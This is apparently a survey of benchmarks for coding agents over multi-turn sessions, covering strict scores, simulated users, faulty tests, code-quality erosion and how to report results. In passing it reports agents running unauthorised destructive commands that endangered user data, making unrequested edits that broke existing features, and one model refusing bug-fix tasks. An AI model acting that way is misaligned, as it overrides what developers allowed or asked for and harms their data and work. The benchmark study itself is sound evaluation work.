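Moving GLM-5.2 from Claude Code to OpenCode lowered its CSR by less than 4 percentage points but cut its C-ISR almost in half. Its C-ISR in OpenCode was lower than Gemini's or Claude Opus 4.6's in Claude Code, so comparing models across the two harnesses could reverse their order. Within each harness, the strongest models stayed near the top.

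Much of GLM-5.2's loss came at the start. Its C-ISR in turns 1 and 2 was 27.6% in Claude Code and 15.0% in OpenCode, before either harness had a long conversation to manage. CSR then declined less in OpenCode, and by turns 9 and 10 the two harnesses were only 2 points apart. Wen and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to the way OpenCode manages the conversation, but a lower starting score also leaves less room for decline.

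Ding and colleagues found even larger differences between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the whole checklist in 28% of cases in Claude Code, 20% in Kilo and 40% in Droid. But the overall averages are so close to the Claude Code results that few of the tasks can have run in Kilo or Droid, and those few may have been easier or harder than the rest. Wen and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they used the same sessions in both of their harnesses.

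### Strict scores and minor rules

One example constraint in *MTAC-IFBench* requires the agent to end every reply with "meow~". Under C-ISR, leaving this out fails the turn, just as changing a file without making a backup does, and the score doesn't show which mistake occurred.

A trivial rule can also cap the score. If agents write exactly four comment lines per file in only 20% of turns, a turn-level strict score that includes this rule cannot exceed 20%. Agents in *MTAC-IFBench* complied almost perfectly with rules about file encoding and location, but did worst on exact quantities, coordinated steps, and consistent naming and programming style. In *Harness-IF*, however, numerical limits were the easiest of the six types of rule, with 82.6% compliance. The difficulty of a category and the level of a strict score therefore both depend heavily on the particular rules included.

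MiniMax, the company that worked with university researchers on *OctoBench*, argues that reporting both kinds of score better reflects a user's real experience. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, offers some support for this. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and 38% of them involved a broken constraint. When a resolution was recorded in the log, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly 91% of the time. Even a minor violation can therefore take up a developer's time, and a strict score estimates how often a turn would need no correction.

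Telling a model once which checks it failed may not be enough to get full compliance. When Ding and colleagues did this for runs that had failed some checks, the rate of full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but no model got above 46%.

Violations in the same real sessions also varied in severity. About 90% of episodes created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The worst included unauthorised destructive commands, some of which put users' data at risk. The exact share is uncertain because the severity labels were the least accurate in the study, matching the experts' labels in 64% of a sample.

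C-ISR is therefore a poor measure of usefulness on its own. A turn that satisfies 12 of 13 constraints may be acceptable if it only lacks a "TODO", but it may also have deleted something important. CSR doesn't separate these cases either, because it also gives every constraint the same weight. A benchmark could apply the all-or-nothing rule only to constraints that protect data, security or other people's work, and report the share satisfied for the rest. Developers could then judge whether an agent is safe to run unsupervised separately from how much cleanup its work will need.

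## Sessions with simulated users

Some benchmarks have a language model play the user, reading each of the agent's replies and deciding what to say next. Different agents therefore get different requests at the same turn, so comparing their turn scores reveals little. But the final code must meet the same requirements in every session, and testers can run the same tests on it, so whole-session success is the natural score.

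An agent can also influence how many turns it gets. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user had mentioned the remaining requirements. An agent that does this could follow nearly every instruction it receives and still deliver a program that lacks much of what the user wanted.

### Requirements revealed one at a time

Scale AI released *SWE-INTERACT* in June 2026. It has 75 tasks, 25 from each of three benchmarks that normally give the agent a full task description. The simulated user knows the full description but opens with a vague request. In one task, the user asks for a layer that lets one network connection carry several independent streams of data. Once the agent has built something, the user objects to the configuration settings, then to the names of the usage counters, then to the method for opening a stream.

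This user is modelled on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of developer in *SWE-chat*, whose messages are short and casual but exact about details. The simulator can search and read the files in the agent's workspace but can't edit code or run tests. It is instructed to raise one problem at a time and to look for missing features before approving the work. It isn't told what the hidden tests check. After the session, the original benchmark's tests and grading criteria determine whether the final code is correct.

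| Model | Full description, one turn | Requirements revealed gradually | 95% interval for gradual sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 20.2–34.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 18.5–32.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 12.1–24.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 9.9–21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 13.2–25.7% |

The intervals come from 150 sessions per model, two for each of 75 tasks. They are somewhat too narrow, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. But the drop for the two best models is too large to be chance. The same method gives an interval of about 40 to 62% for Opus 4.8's single-turn score. Even if the two sessions for each task counted as one result, the interval for its gradual sessions would reach only about 38%. Sonnet's much smaller drop could easily be chance.

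#### The part of the drop that comes from the simulator

Other sessions used a neutral user, who gives the requirements when the agent asks and isn't told to withhold them. With the same model playing the user in both cases, Opus 4.8 completed 29.3% of tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the nitpicker. It completed 50.7% when given the full description, so about three quarters of the drop occurred even with the neutral user. GPT 5.5 showed a similar pattern. Revealing requirements one at a time therefore explains only part of the drop.

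Some of the rest may come from details that the simulated user changed or left out. GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed sessions, and about 12% of its labels marked a requirement that the user had never mentioned. In one task, the hidden tests called a function with one argument, but the user had described only a two-argument version. Such failures are faults in the benchmark, and they lower only the multi-turn score. Researchers could measure their effect by having the simulated user paste the original description into its first message, much as Zhang and colleagues gave the complete task at the start of their control conversations.

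Most failures had other causes. About a third of the labels marked technical mistakes, and another third marked earlier requirements that the agent never implemented. The label for these requirements is "forgotten", but they wouldn't count towards a forgetting rate, because the code never satisfied them. The agents usually came close to completing the tasks. According to a judge model, the final code of GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of each task's goals on average.

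### Turns needed to fix a bug

*UserSWE*, released in October 2026, measures how quickly an agent fixes a bug with a user's help. To find out how developers describe bugs, its creators at Tencent analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant used inside the company. In the 13,530 sessions that changed code, a language model labelled whether the developer described the symptom clearly and whether they suggested a cause. About 53% of these sessions opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no suggested cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and the correct cause.

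These labels define eight personas. Each task has a sequence of personas drawn in advance, based on how often real developers switched between them. Every agent gets the same opening message and the same sequence. The facts that the user may reveal are also fixed, but which one comes next depends on the agent's reply and the latest test results. In one example, exported dates are a day early because the program converts the time zone twice. A user with a wrong theory might insist that the template is to blame until the agent produces evidence from the code or a test.

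Fifty of the 72 tasks have one bug and a limit of five turns. The other 22 have two related bugs and a limit of eight turns, and the user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first. Tests run after every turn, and the session ends when they all pass.

The main score is the length-discounted pass rate (LDPR), which gives more credit for finishing early. If K is the turn limit and k is the number of turns used, the score for a task is:

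LDPR = (K + 1 − k) ÷ K if all the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code, for example because it asks a question, counts as half a turn. With a limit of five turns, an agent scores 1 if it fixes the bug in turn 1, 0.6 if it does so in turn 3 and 0.2 in turn 5. If it asks one question and then fixes the bug, it has used 1.5 turns and scores 0.9. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

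| Agent | Fixed in turn 1 | Fixed within 3 turns | Fixed within 8 turns | LDPR | 95% interval for LDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 | 0.553–0.722 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 | 0.499–0.684 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 0.569 | 0.486–0.649 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 | 0.481–0.639 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 | 0.301–0.485 |

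Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most tasks in turn 1, even though its refusals counted as failures. Of these five agents, GPT-6 Astra fixed the fewest tasks in turn 1 but the most by turn 8. The turn 1 percentages understate how well the agents did, because they include two-bug tasks, which no agent can finish in one turn. Fable fixed 23 tasks in turn 1, which is 31.9% of all the tasks but 46% of the 50 that an agent could finish in one turn.

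LDPR combines speed and success, so very different agents can get the same score. An agent that fixes every one-bug task in turn 5 averages 0.2 on those tasks, as does an agent that fixes a fifth of them in turn 1 and never fixes the rest. A developer who can't solve the bug alone would surely prefer the slow agent, so LDPR should be reported with the final success rate.

The discount makes it easier to tell agents apart. When all 55 pairs of agents were compared on the same tasks, 17 pairs differed reliably on LDPR, but only five did on final success. The leading agents' final scores are too close to rank them with much confidence.

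### Feedback from browser tests

In *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a short request for a website, such as a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts, and builds it. A second agent opens the site in a browser and works through a hidden list of about 16 checks, each with several expected outcomes. For example, it might choose another version of a product and see whether the price changes. A language model playing the user turns the failures into written feedback, and the first agent revises the site. Each of the 50 projects gets three rounds, including the initial version.

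GPT-5.4 in the OpenHands harness achieved the best result. After three rounds, it had passed 90.1% of the checks, weighted by difficulty, but completed only 52% of the projects. A project counts as complete only if the site passes every check.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also gave agents the full specification in a single round without feedback. Four models in the Claude Code harness had these results:

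| Model | Full specification, one round | Short request, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Projects completed after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 68.1% | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% | 44% |
| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% | 24% |

The short request lowered Sonnet's score by 12 percentage points, and two rounds of feedback then raised it by 34. The final score was higher than with the full specification, but the comparison favours the longer sessions because they include two chances to repair the site using feedback from the hidden checks. An agent with both the full specification and the same feedback would probably score even higher.

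Sonnet reached 100% when the researchers extended its sessions to eight rounds. They take this as evidence that the tasks are solvable and the feedback causes no regressions. However, they describe the pass rate as cumulative, which may mean that a check still counts as passed after a later edit breaks it. If so, regressions can't lower the score, and a score of 100% doesn't guarantee that the final site passes every check.

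### New requirements and help

Session scores fell by about half for the best models in *SWE-INTERACT* but rose with each round in *Asuka-Bench*. Much of the difference comes from what the user's messages contain and which result the scores are compared with. Later messages in *SWE-INTERACT* contain requirements that an agent in the single-turn version knows from the start, while those in *Asuka-Bench* contain test results that an agent in the single-round version never sees. An error report can also reveal a requirement the user hadn't stated.

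A simulated user can supply part of the answer. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives its simulator the reference solution as well as the task, and in one published session a simulated expert tells the agent which line of code to write. In a pilot study of 11 tasks, the agent solved three from the original description and three or four with each of three types of simulated user. But it broke existing tests in four or five tasks with a simulated user, compared with two from the original description. The help may have offset some of the damage from extra edits, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

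In other benchmarks, the agent has to ask for missing details. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) converts 500 software problems into conversations that open with a short query. The simulated user knows the full problem report but not the solution, and replies only when the agent sends a message. GPT-5 mini solved 34.3% of the problems in the standard OpenHands harness, and 58.8% when instructed to list the missing details and ask about them. An agent that could have written the code can therefore get a low session score because it asked too few questions.

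*Talk2Code* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to write code from the ability to gather requirements. In one track, the model receives a conversation that is complete except for the final code, which it has to write. In the other, it holds the conversation itself. The researchers test the code in both tracks but rate the quality of the interaction only in the second. They also write conversations for novice, intermediate and expert users working on the same task. If a model does well with the finished conversation but badly in its own, the problem is probably how it gathers requirements.

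#### Counting corrections

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measure help directly by counting how often the user has to correct the agent. They built 109 tasks from real coding sessions, which they selected from 11,260 recordings. The simulated user knows what the original developer asked for and when. After each turn it can send a message or stay silent, and silence is the default. A language model then labels each message, and the correction score for a session is:

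User Correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of hints that something may be wrong

New requirements, genuine questions and approvals don't count as corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest corrections, at 1.38 per session, and succeeded in 63% of its runs. MiniMax 2.7 had the most, at 2.17, and succeeded in 40%. A run succeeds if a judge model finds that it met goals worth at least 85% of the total weight. The original developers' code reached that level in about 78% of the tasks where Wu and colleagues could recover it, partly because some goals concern explanations or other work that code alone can't show.

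Across seven models, the correlation between corrections and success was −0.92. The two are correlated partly because the same mistake can cause a correction and lower the final score. User Correction is more informative when two agents succeed equally often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded in 58% of runs and needed an average of 1.59 corrections, so neither appears to save the user more work than the other. GPT-5.5 succeeded in both runs on slightly more tasks (48%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6).

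*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) combines success and effort in one score. It multiplies the share of goals the agent met by (r + 1) ÷ (s + 1), where r is the number of follow-up messages the real user sent in the original session and s is the number the simulated user sent. If the real user sent six follow-up messages and the agent meets 80% of the goals after four from the simulated user, it scores 112%. The score adjusts for how much guidance each task originally needed, but a message that adds a requirement lowers the score as much as one that corrects the agent.

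### Resemblance to real users

Wu and colleagues tested whether their simulated user seemed human by showing four people pairs of conversations, one with the original developer and one with the simulator. The participants mistook the simulated conversation for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulator can sound like a person and still react differently. Kim and colleagues tested this with 89 recorded sessions in which the real developer had objected to something the agent did. They told one agent to avoid those actions and another to repeat them. If the simulated user reacts as the real one did, the agent told to avoid them should get better results. That agent won 66.3% of comparisons with the researchers' own simulator, counting ties as half. It won 55.6% with the simulator from *SWE-Together* and 50.6% with one based on *SWE-INTERACT*,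 neither of which differs reliably from chance.

They then used a language model to look for particular errors. The table gives the share of sessions in which each simulator made the error at least once:

| Simulator | Made a request too early | Asked for work the real user never requested | Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in | Left out a request that still applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
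| Based on *SWE-INTERACT* | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| *SWE-Together* | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The *SWE-Together* simulator keeps to the original developer's messages, so it often has no suitable reply when an agent makes a new mistake. Its users may sound real partly because they repeat what real users wrote. The version of *SWE-INTERACT* in this test used a different model and source of requirements from the published benchmark, so its error rates may not apply to that benchmark. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the simulator that did best on it.

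Kim and colleagues also asked 16 developers to judge simulations of themselves. The developers said 49% of the messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

#### The same agent with people and with simulators

How closely simulated users resemble people matters for a benchmark mainly if it changes how often agents succeed. The most direct test is to give people and simulators the same tasks with the same agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 customer service tasks from *τ-bench*. The simulators were too cooperative, tended to give all their information at once and rarely complained about mistakes. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

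The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7. But simulators ranked differently on how closely the agent's success rate with them matched its rate with people. Averaged across tasks grouped by difficulty, the two rates differed by about 10 percentage points with GPT-4o as the user and about 17 with GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher on the index. Two groups of people differed by about 8 points, so GPT-4o was nearly as good a substitute as another group of people on this measure. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) likewise concludes that developers of simulators need to check outcomes separately from resemblance.

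Simulated users can also make scores either too high or too low. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries on online shopping tasks. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A benchmark with both kinds of task could therefore have an accurate average score even though the scores for each kind were wrong. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Coding sessions may differ, because developers can read the code and usually know more about the task than a customer does.

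### Results with a different simulator

The creators of *SWE-INTERACT* ran every task with two models in the role of the user. GPT 5.5 spread the requirements over more messages than Claude Opus 4.7 and inspected the agent's files several times as often:

| Agent | Completed with Opus 4.7 as user | Completed with GPT 5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
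| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

GPT 5.5 was the best agent with one simulator, and Opus 4.8 was the best with the other. The creators suggest that GPT 5.5 is the better simulated user because its detailed criticism gives agents a complete set of requirements by the end. But only two of the five agents improved, and Opus 4.8's gain of 8 percentage points is six tasks out of 75.

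The simulated user's style can affect scores, as can the model that plays the user. *UserSWE* repeated the 50 one-bug tasks with a user who always described the symptom clearly and suggested the right cause. GPT-6 Astra's LDPR rose from 0.580 to 0.656, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.668 to 0.688. Kimi K3's fell from 0.470 to 0.428, which may be chance. Such users are rare in practice. Users stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue in only 0.72% of the real sessions, although most sessions didn't last that long.

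Kim and colleagues found a larger change in ranking when they grouped tasks by how the original developer had worked. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where every request was independent of what happened during the session, but fourth on the 23 tasks where some requests arose only in response to events, such as a failing test. Each model attempted each task once, so the exact positions are uncertain.

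Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by running every agent with several simulators and publishing the results for each simulator separately. In the pooled results of *SWE-INTERACT*, Opus 4.8 leads GPT 5.5 by 2 percentage points. Changing the simulated user raised Opus 4.8's score by four times that much.

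## What the scores can show about reliability

A coding agent's reliability for a particular user is the chance that any given session ends with every active requirement met. That chance depends on the user's tasks. If an agent completes 60% of short sessions and 10% of long ones, it scores 35% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but a developer who has nine short sessions for every long one should expect it to complete 55%.

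Other conditions matter just as much. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoTrace*, ran four models on *EVOCODE-BENCH* to test a tool that points an agent to the files a new requirement affects. They also ran the models without the tool. The table combines those results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the result that Shen and colleagues published for the same model:

| Harness | Attempts per task | Condition for success | Tasks completed |
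|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | Best of four | Every turn passed | 5 of 26 |
| Terminus-2 | One | Every turn passed | 1 of 26 |
| Terminus-2 | One | Final code passes all tests | 3 of 26 |
| Claude Code | One | Every turn passed | 5 of 26 |
| Claude Code | One | Final code passes all tests | 11 of 26 |

The first row comes from Shen and colleagues, who set the model to high reasoning effort, while Liu and colleagues kept the default. Completion rates for the same model on the same tasks therefore range from 4% to 42%.

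Six of Claude Code's eleven successful sessions included at least one failed turn, so fail-stop scoring would not have counted them as successes. In some of these six, a later instruction may have replaced the requirement the agent had missed, so the agent didn't necessarily repair its mistake.

### Too few tasks to rank the best agents

The highest completion rate that Shen and colleagues report is 11 of 26 tasks, for Claude Opus 4.7. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed rate p on n tasks, the 95% interval is:

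[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 11/26, the interval is 25.5% to 61.1%. GPT-5.5 completed 10 of the 26 tasks, so its interval is 22.4% to 57.5%. Both intervals are for the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. This comparison uses only the tasks that exactly one agent completed. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that completed such a task. With five such tasks, the same agent would complete all of them by chance 6% of the time, and with six, 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 leads by one task, but an agent needs a lead of at least six to pass the usual 5% threshold, and more if the other agent completed any tasks that it didn't.

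Estimating a completion rate near 40% with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 370 tasks, and a margin of ten takes about 90. Reaching those numbers is hard when sessions are long, because people have to write and check every instruction and test, and the runs use many tokens. The multi-turn runs on 26 tasks alone used 24.4 billion. Running the same tasks more times gives a better estimate of how an agent does on those tasks, but doesn't show how it would do on others.

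The interval is also valid only if the 26 tasks are a random sample of the work a developer cares about. Engineers wrote them for the benchmark, so the real uncertainty for any given developer is larger.

### Wrong verdicts in strict scores

In *MTAC-IFBench*, the automatic checks agreed with human reviewers on about 92% of constraints, and an average turn has 13 constraints. If errors were independent, all 13 verdicts would agree with the reviewers in 0.92¹³, or about 34%, of turns. The strict score would be right more often than that, because a turn in which the agent breaks three constraints still correctly fails if the checker misses one of them.

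A false failure does more harm, because it always turns a fully compliant turn into a failed one. A false pass raises the strict score only if it hides the last remaining violation. The agreement scores that Wen and colleagues published imply that, of 400 sampled constraints, the checks and the reviewers both passed 269 and both failed 100. They disagreed on the other 31, but the published scores don't reveal how many of these were false failures. The effect on a compliant turn could therefore be anything from none to severe:

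| False failures among the 31 disagreements | Satisfied constraints that the checks wrongly fail | Chance that a compliant turn with 13 constraints passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Half | 5.4% | 48% |
| All | 10.3% | 24% |

In the middle case, GLM-5.2's published rate of 12.7% fully compliant turns could reflect a true rate of up to about 26%. The distortion is probably smaller in practice because scoring errors tend to cluster. A faulty script repeatedly gives the wrong result for the same rule, so more of the other turns are scored correctly.

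Checks of whole functions are less accurate. The judge agent matched the reviewers on 85.5% of them. A project has about 16 such checks, so if errors were independent, every verdict would be right in only 8% of projects. Some of this disagreement is about what the requirement meant, since two human reviewers initially agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Publishing the number of false failures and false passes separately would let readers correct for both.

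### Faulty and missing tests

Unit tests give more repeatable results than a judge model, but they can also be wrong. Their errors matter more over a whole session because testers rerun old tests after every turn. Suppose each turn's tests have a 2% chance of rejecting correct code. An agent that always wrote correct code would then complete only 83% of nine-turn sessions. If a test checks for something the user never asked for, an agent can pass only by guessing.

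Missing tests raise a strict score, because untested requirements count as satisfied. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of ten requirements, it satisfies all ten in 35% of sessions. If only eight were tested, its measured score would be 43%.

Recent audits have found both kinds of fault in large numbers. SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used benchmark in which an agent receives one full request about a real software project. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed its 731 public tasks with the help of 23 engineers, and repaired or removed 480 of them:

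| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment affects the result | 247 | Correct code fails |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Correct code fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct code fails |
| Tests are insufficient | 34 | Incomplete code passes |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task becomes easier |
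| Other | 21 | Varies |

One task required the agent to use the name of an application's folder. Two of the four agent set-ups returned "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test checked for "Sample". In another task, the agent had to add a cache, but code that never stored anything in it would have passed.

Many of the repairs only narrowed which tests the grading software ran, to keep unrelated failures and timeouts from affecting the score. The figure of 480 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the original results were wrong. Dan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

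A reviewer's suspicion isn't enough to prove that a test is faulty. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write code from each revised instruction. They kept the revision only if that code passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an automated method for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, in which an agent writes a solution that follows the instructions but differs from the reference solution in one suspicious detail. If that solution fails the tests, they are probably checking how the original programmer happened to write the code.

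Missing tests also inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 11,041 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, another single-request benchmark. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but even half as many rejections would matter when leading agents' scores are a few points apart.

These audits cover single requests, but their findings apply directly to *SWE-INTERACT*, which took 25 of its 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It appeared four months before the repaired version. If 30% of those 25 tasks are broken, seven or eight have unreliable results. A task that no agent can pass lowers both the single-turn and the gradual scores, which makes the gap between them look smaller.

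### Code quality over successive changes

Even accurate tests check only what a program does. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out design decisions and code quality. *SlopCodeBench* measures code quality directly, over 36 problems with three to eight stages each (196 stages in total). The agent starts each stage from its own files, without the earlier conversation. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

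The benchmark has two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every branch and loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 16 × √100 = 160 and the small ones weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 67%.

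The benchmark's creators compared agents' programs with 473 Python projects by human developers:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

They also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code. That comparison is weaker because one side is a complete new feature in a small program, and the other is the change between two sampled versions of a project that is often much larger. In a large project, a single edit changes the average very little.

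The results don't establish that poor structure makes agents fail. When GPT-5.5 was prompted to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of stages in which the program passed every test so far also fell, from 29 to 18. Cleaner code didn't help this agent within eight stages, although it might help in a longer project or when a person has to maintain the program. Quality is best reported as a separate score because test results may not reflect it.

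Tests also don't detect unrequested edits unless those edits break something. Liu and colleagues found that 55% of source-file edits in failed turns after the first were to files the reference solution didn't change. In one case, an agent unnecessarily rewrote a shared file and lost an existing command. But a correct solution can change different files from the reference, and Liu and colleagues don't report the same figure for successful turns, so we can't tell how many of these edits were unnecessary. Pass-or-fail tests also don't measure how severe a failure is.

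### Results for the newest models

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has results for newer models than the original study. The table gives the share of stages passed under three rules, from strictest to most lenient:

| Model | All tests so far | All tests for the new stage | Core tests for the new stage | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
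| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 |

Under the strictest rule, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only three of the 196 stages. It passed all the new tests in 62 stages, but in 30 of those at least one older test failed. In most stages it failed some of the new tests, so lost or broken earlier work explains only part of the low scores.

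The same generation of models scores close to 100% on single requests. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Dan and colleagues report 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. But *SlopCodeBench* also requires agents to work out unusual cases that the instructions don't spell out, while Dan and colleagues treat tests for unstated behaviour as faults and correct them. Part of the gap in scores therefore reflects how well an agent anticipates such cases.

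The findings from other benchmarks cover different generations of models:

| Finding | Source | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scores collapse over scripted sessions | *CodeIF-Bench* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Agents rarely satisfy every constraint in late turns | Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 |
| Agents do better from correct code than in their own workspace | Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
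| Completion falls when requirements arrive gradually | *SWE-INTERACT* | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 |
| Most working requirements survive later requests | Feng and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 |
| Agents seldom notice their earlier mistakes | *FeatureArc* | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

The findings in the first four rows may not hold to the same degree for current models. Even the most recent results are slightly out of date, because Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its leaderboards for other benchmarks but not on the one for *SlopCodeBench*.

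### From benchmark scores to real sessions

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if agents with higher scores also do better in real work. Shen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues report no evidence on whether they do, and neither do *SWE-INTERACT* and *SlopCodeBench*. Even if the simulated user is realistic, the scores may not predict how real sessions end.

Researchers could test whether benchmark scores track reliability in use by assigning models to consenting developers at random and recording how often sessions end with accepted code, how many corrections they take, and how much of the code is still in use a month later. Random assignment matters because developers may save their hardest tasks for the model they trust most. The study would also need many models. With only five, chance could explain the correlation even if the benchmark ranking and the ranking in use differed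 only by a swap of two neighbouring models.

Until such studies exist, a high score is evidence that an agent can succeed on tasks like those in the benchmark, under similar conditions. A team can only estimate how well the score predicts performance on its own projects, and it can improve that estimate by running the agent on some of its past tasks.

### The minimum information for a published score

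Readers can interpret a session score only if they know how the sessions ran and what counted as success. Take the statement that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes 42% of the tasks in *EVOCODE-BENCH*. The table shows what a minimum account would include, filled in from the work of Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues:

| Information | DeepSeek V4 Pro's result |
|---|---|
| Model, settings and harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro, default settings, Claude Code |
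| Tasks and session length | 26 software tasks, 5 to 15 turns each |
| Source of the user's messages | Written in advance |
| Rule after a failed turn | The session continues |
| Condition for success | Final code passes the tests for all active requirements |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Whole-session success | 11 of 26 (42.3%), 95% interval 25.5–61.1% |
| Turn score | 44.7% of turns passed, averaged over tasks |
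| Success in repeated attempts | Not reported |
| Accuracy of the tests | Reviewed by people, but no error rate |
| Aspects not tested | Code quality, unrequested edits, severity of failures |

We infer the rule for what happens after a failed turn from sessions that ended with correct code without passing every turn. The turn score here counts a turn as passed only if all active tests pass, so it isn't comparable with a score based only on the current turn's tests. Any description of the score therefore has to state which tests each turn includes.

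For a developer whose projects resemble these tasks, the result suggests that between a quarter and three fifths of sessions would end with every requirement met. Three different sessions would all succeed about 8% of the time at the observed rate, 2% at the low end of the interval and 23% at the high end. The result doesn't show whether a failed session would succeed on a second try. To measure that, Liu and colleagues would have to run each task several times and publish the number of successes for each one.
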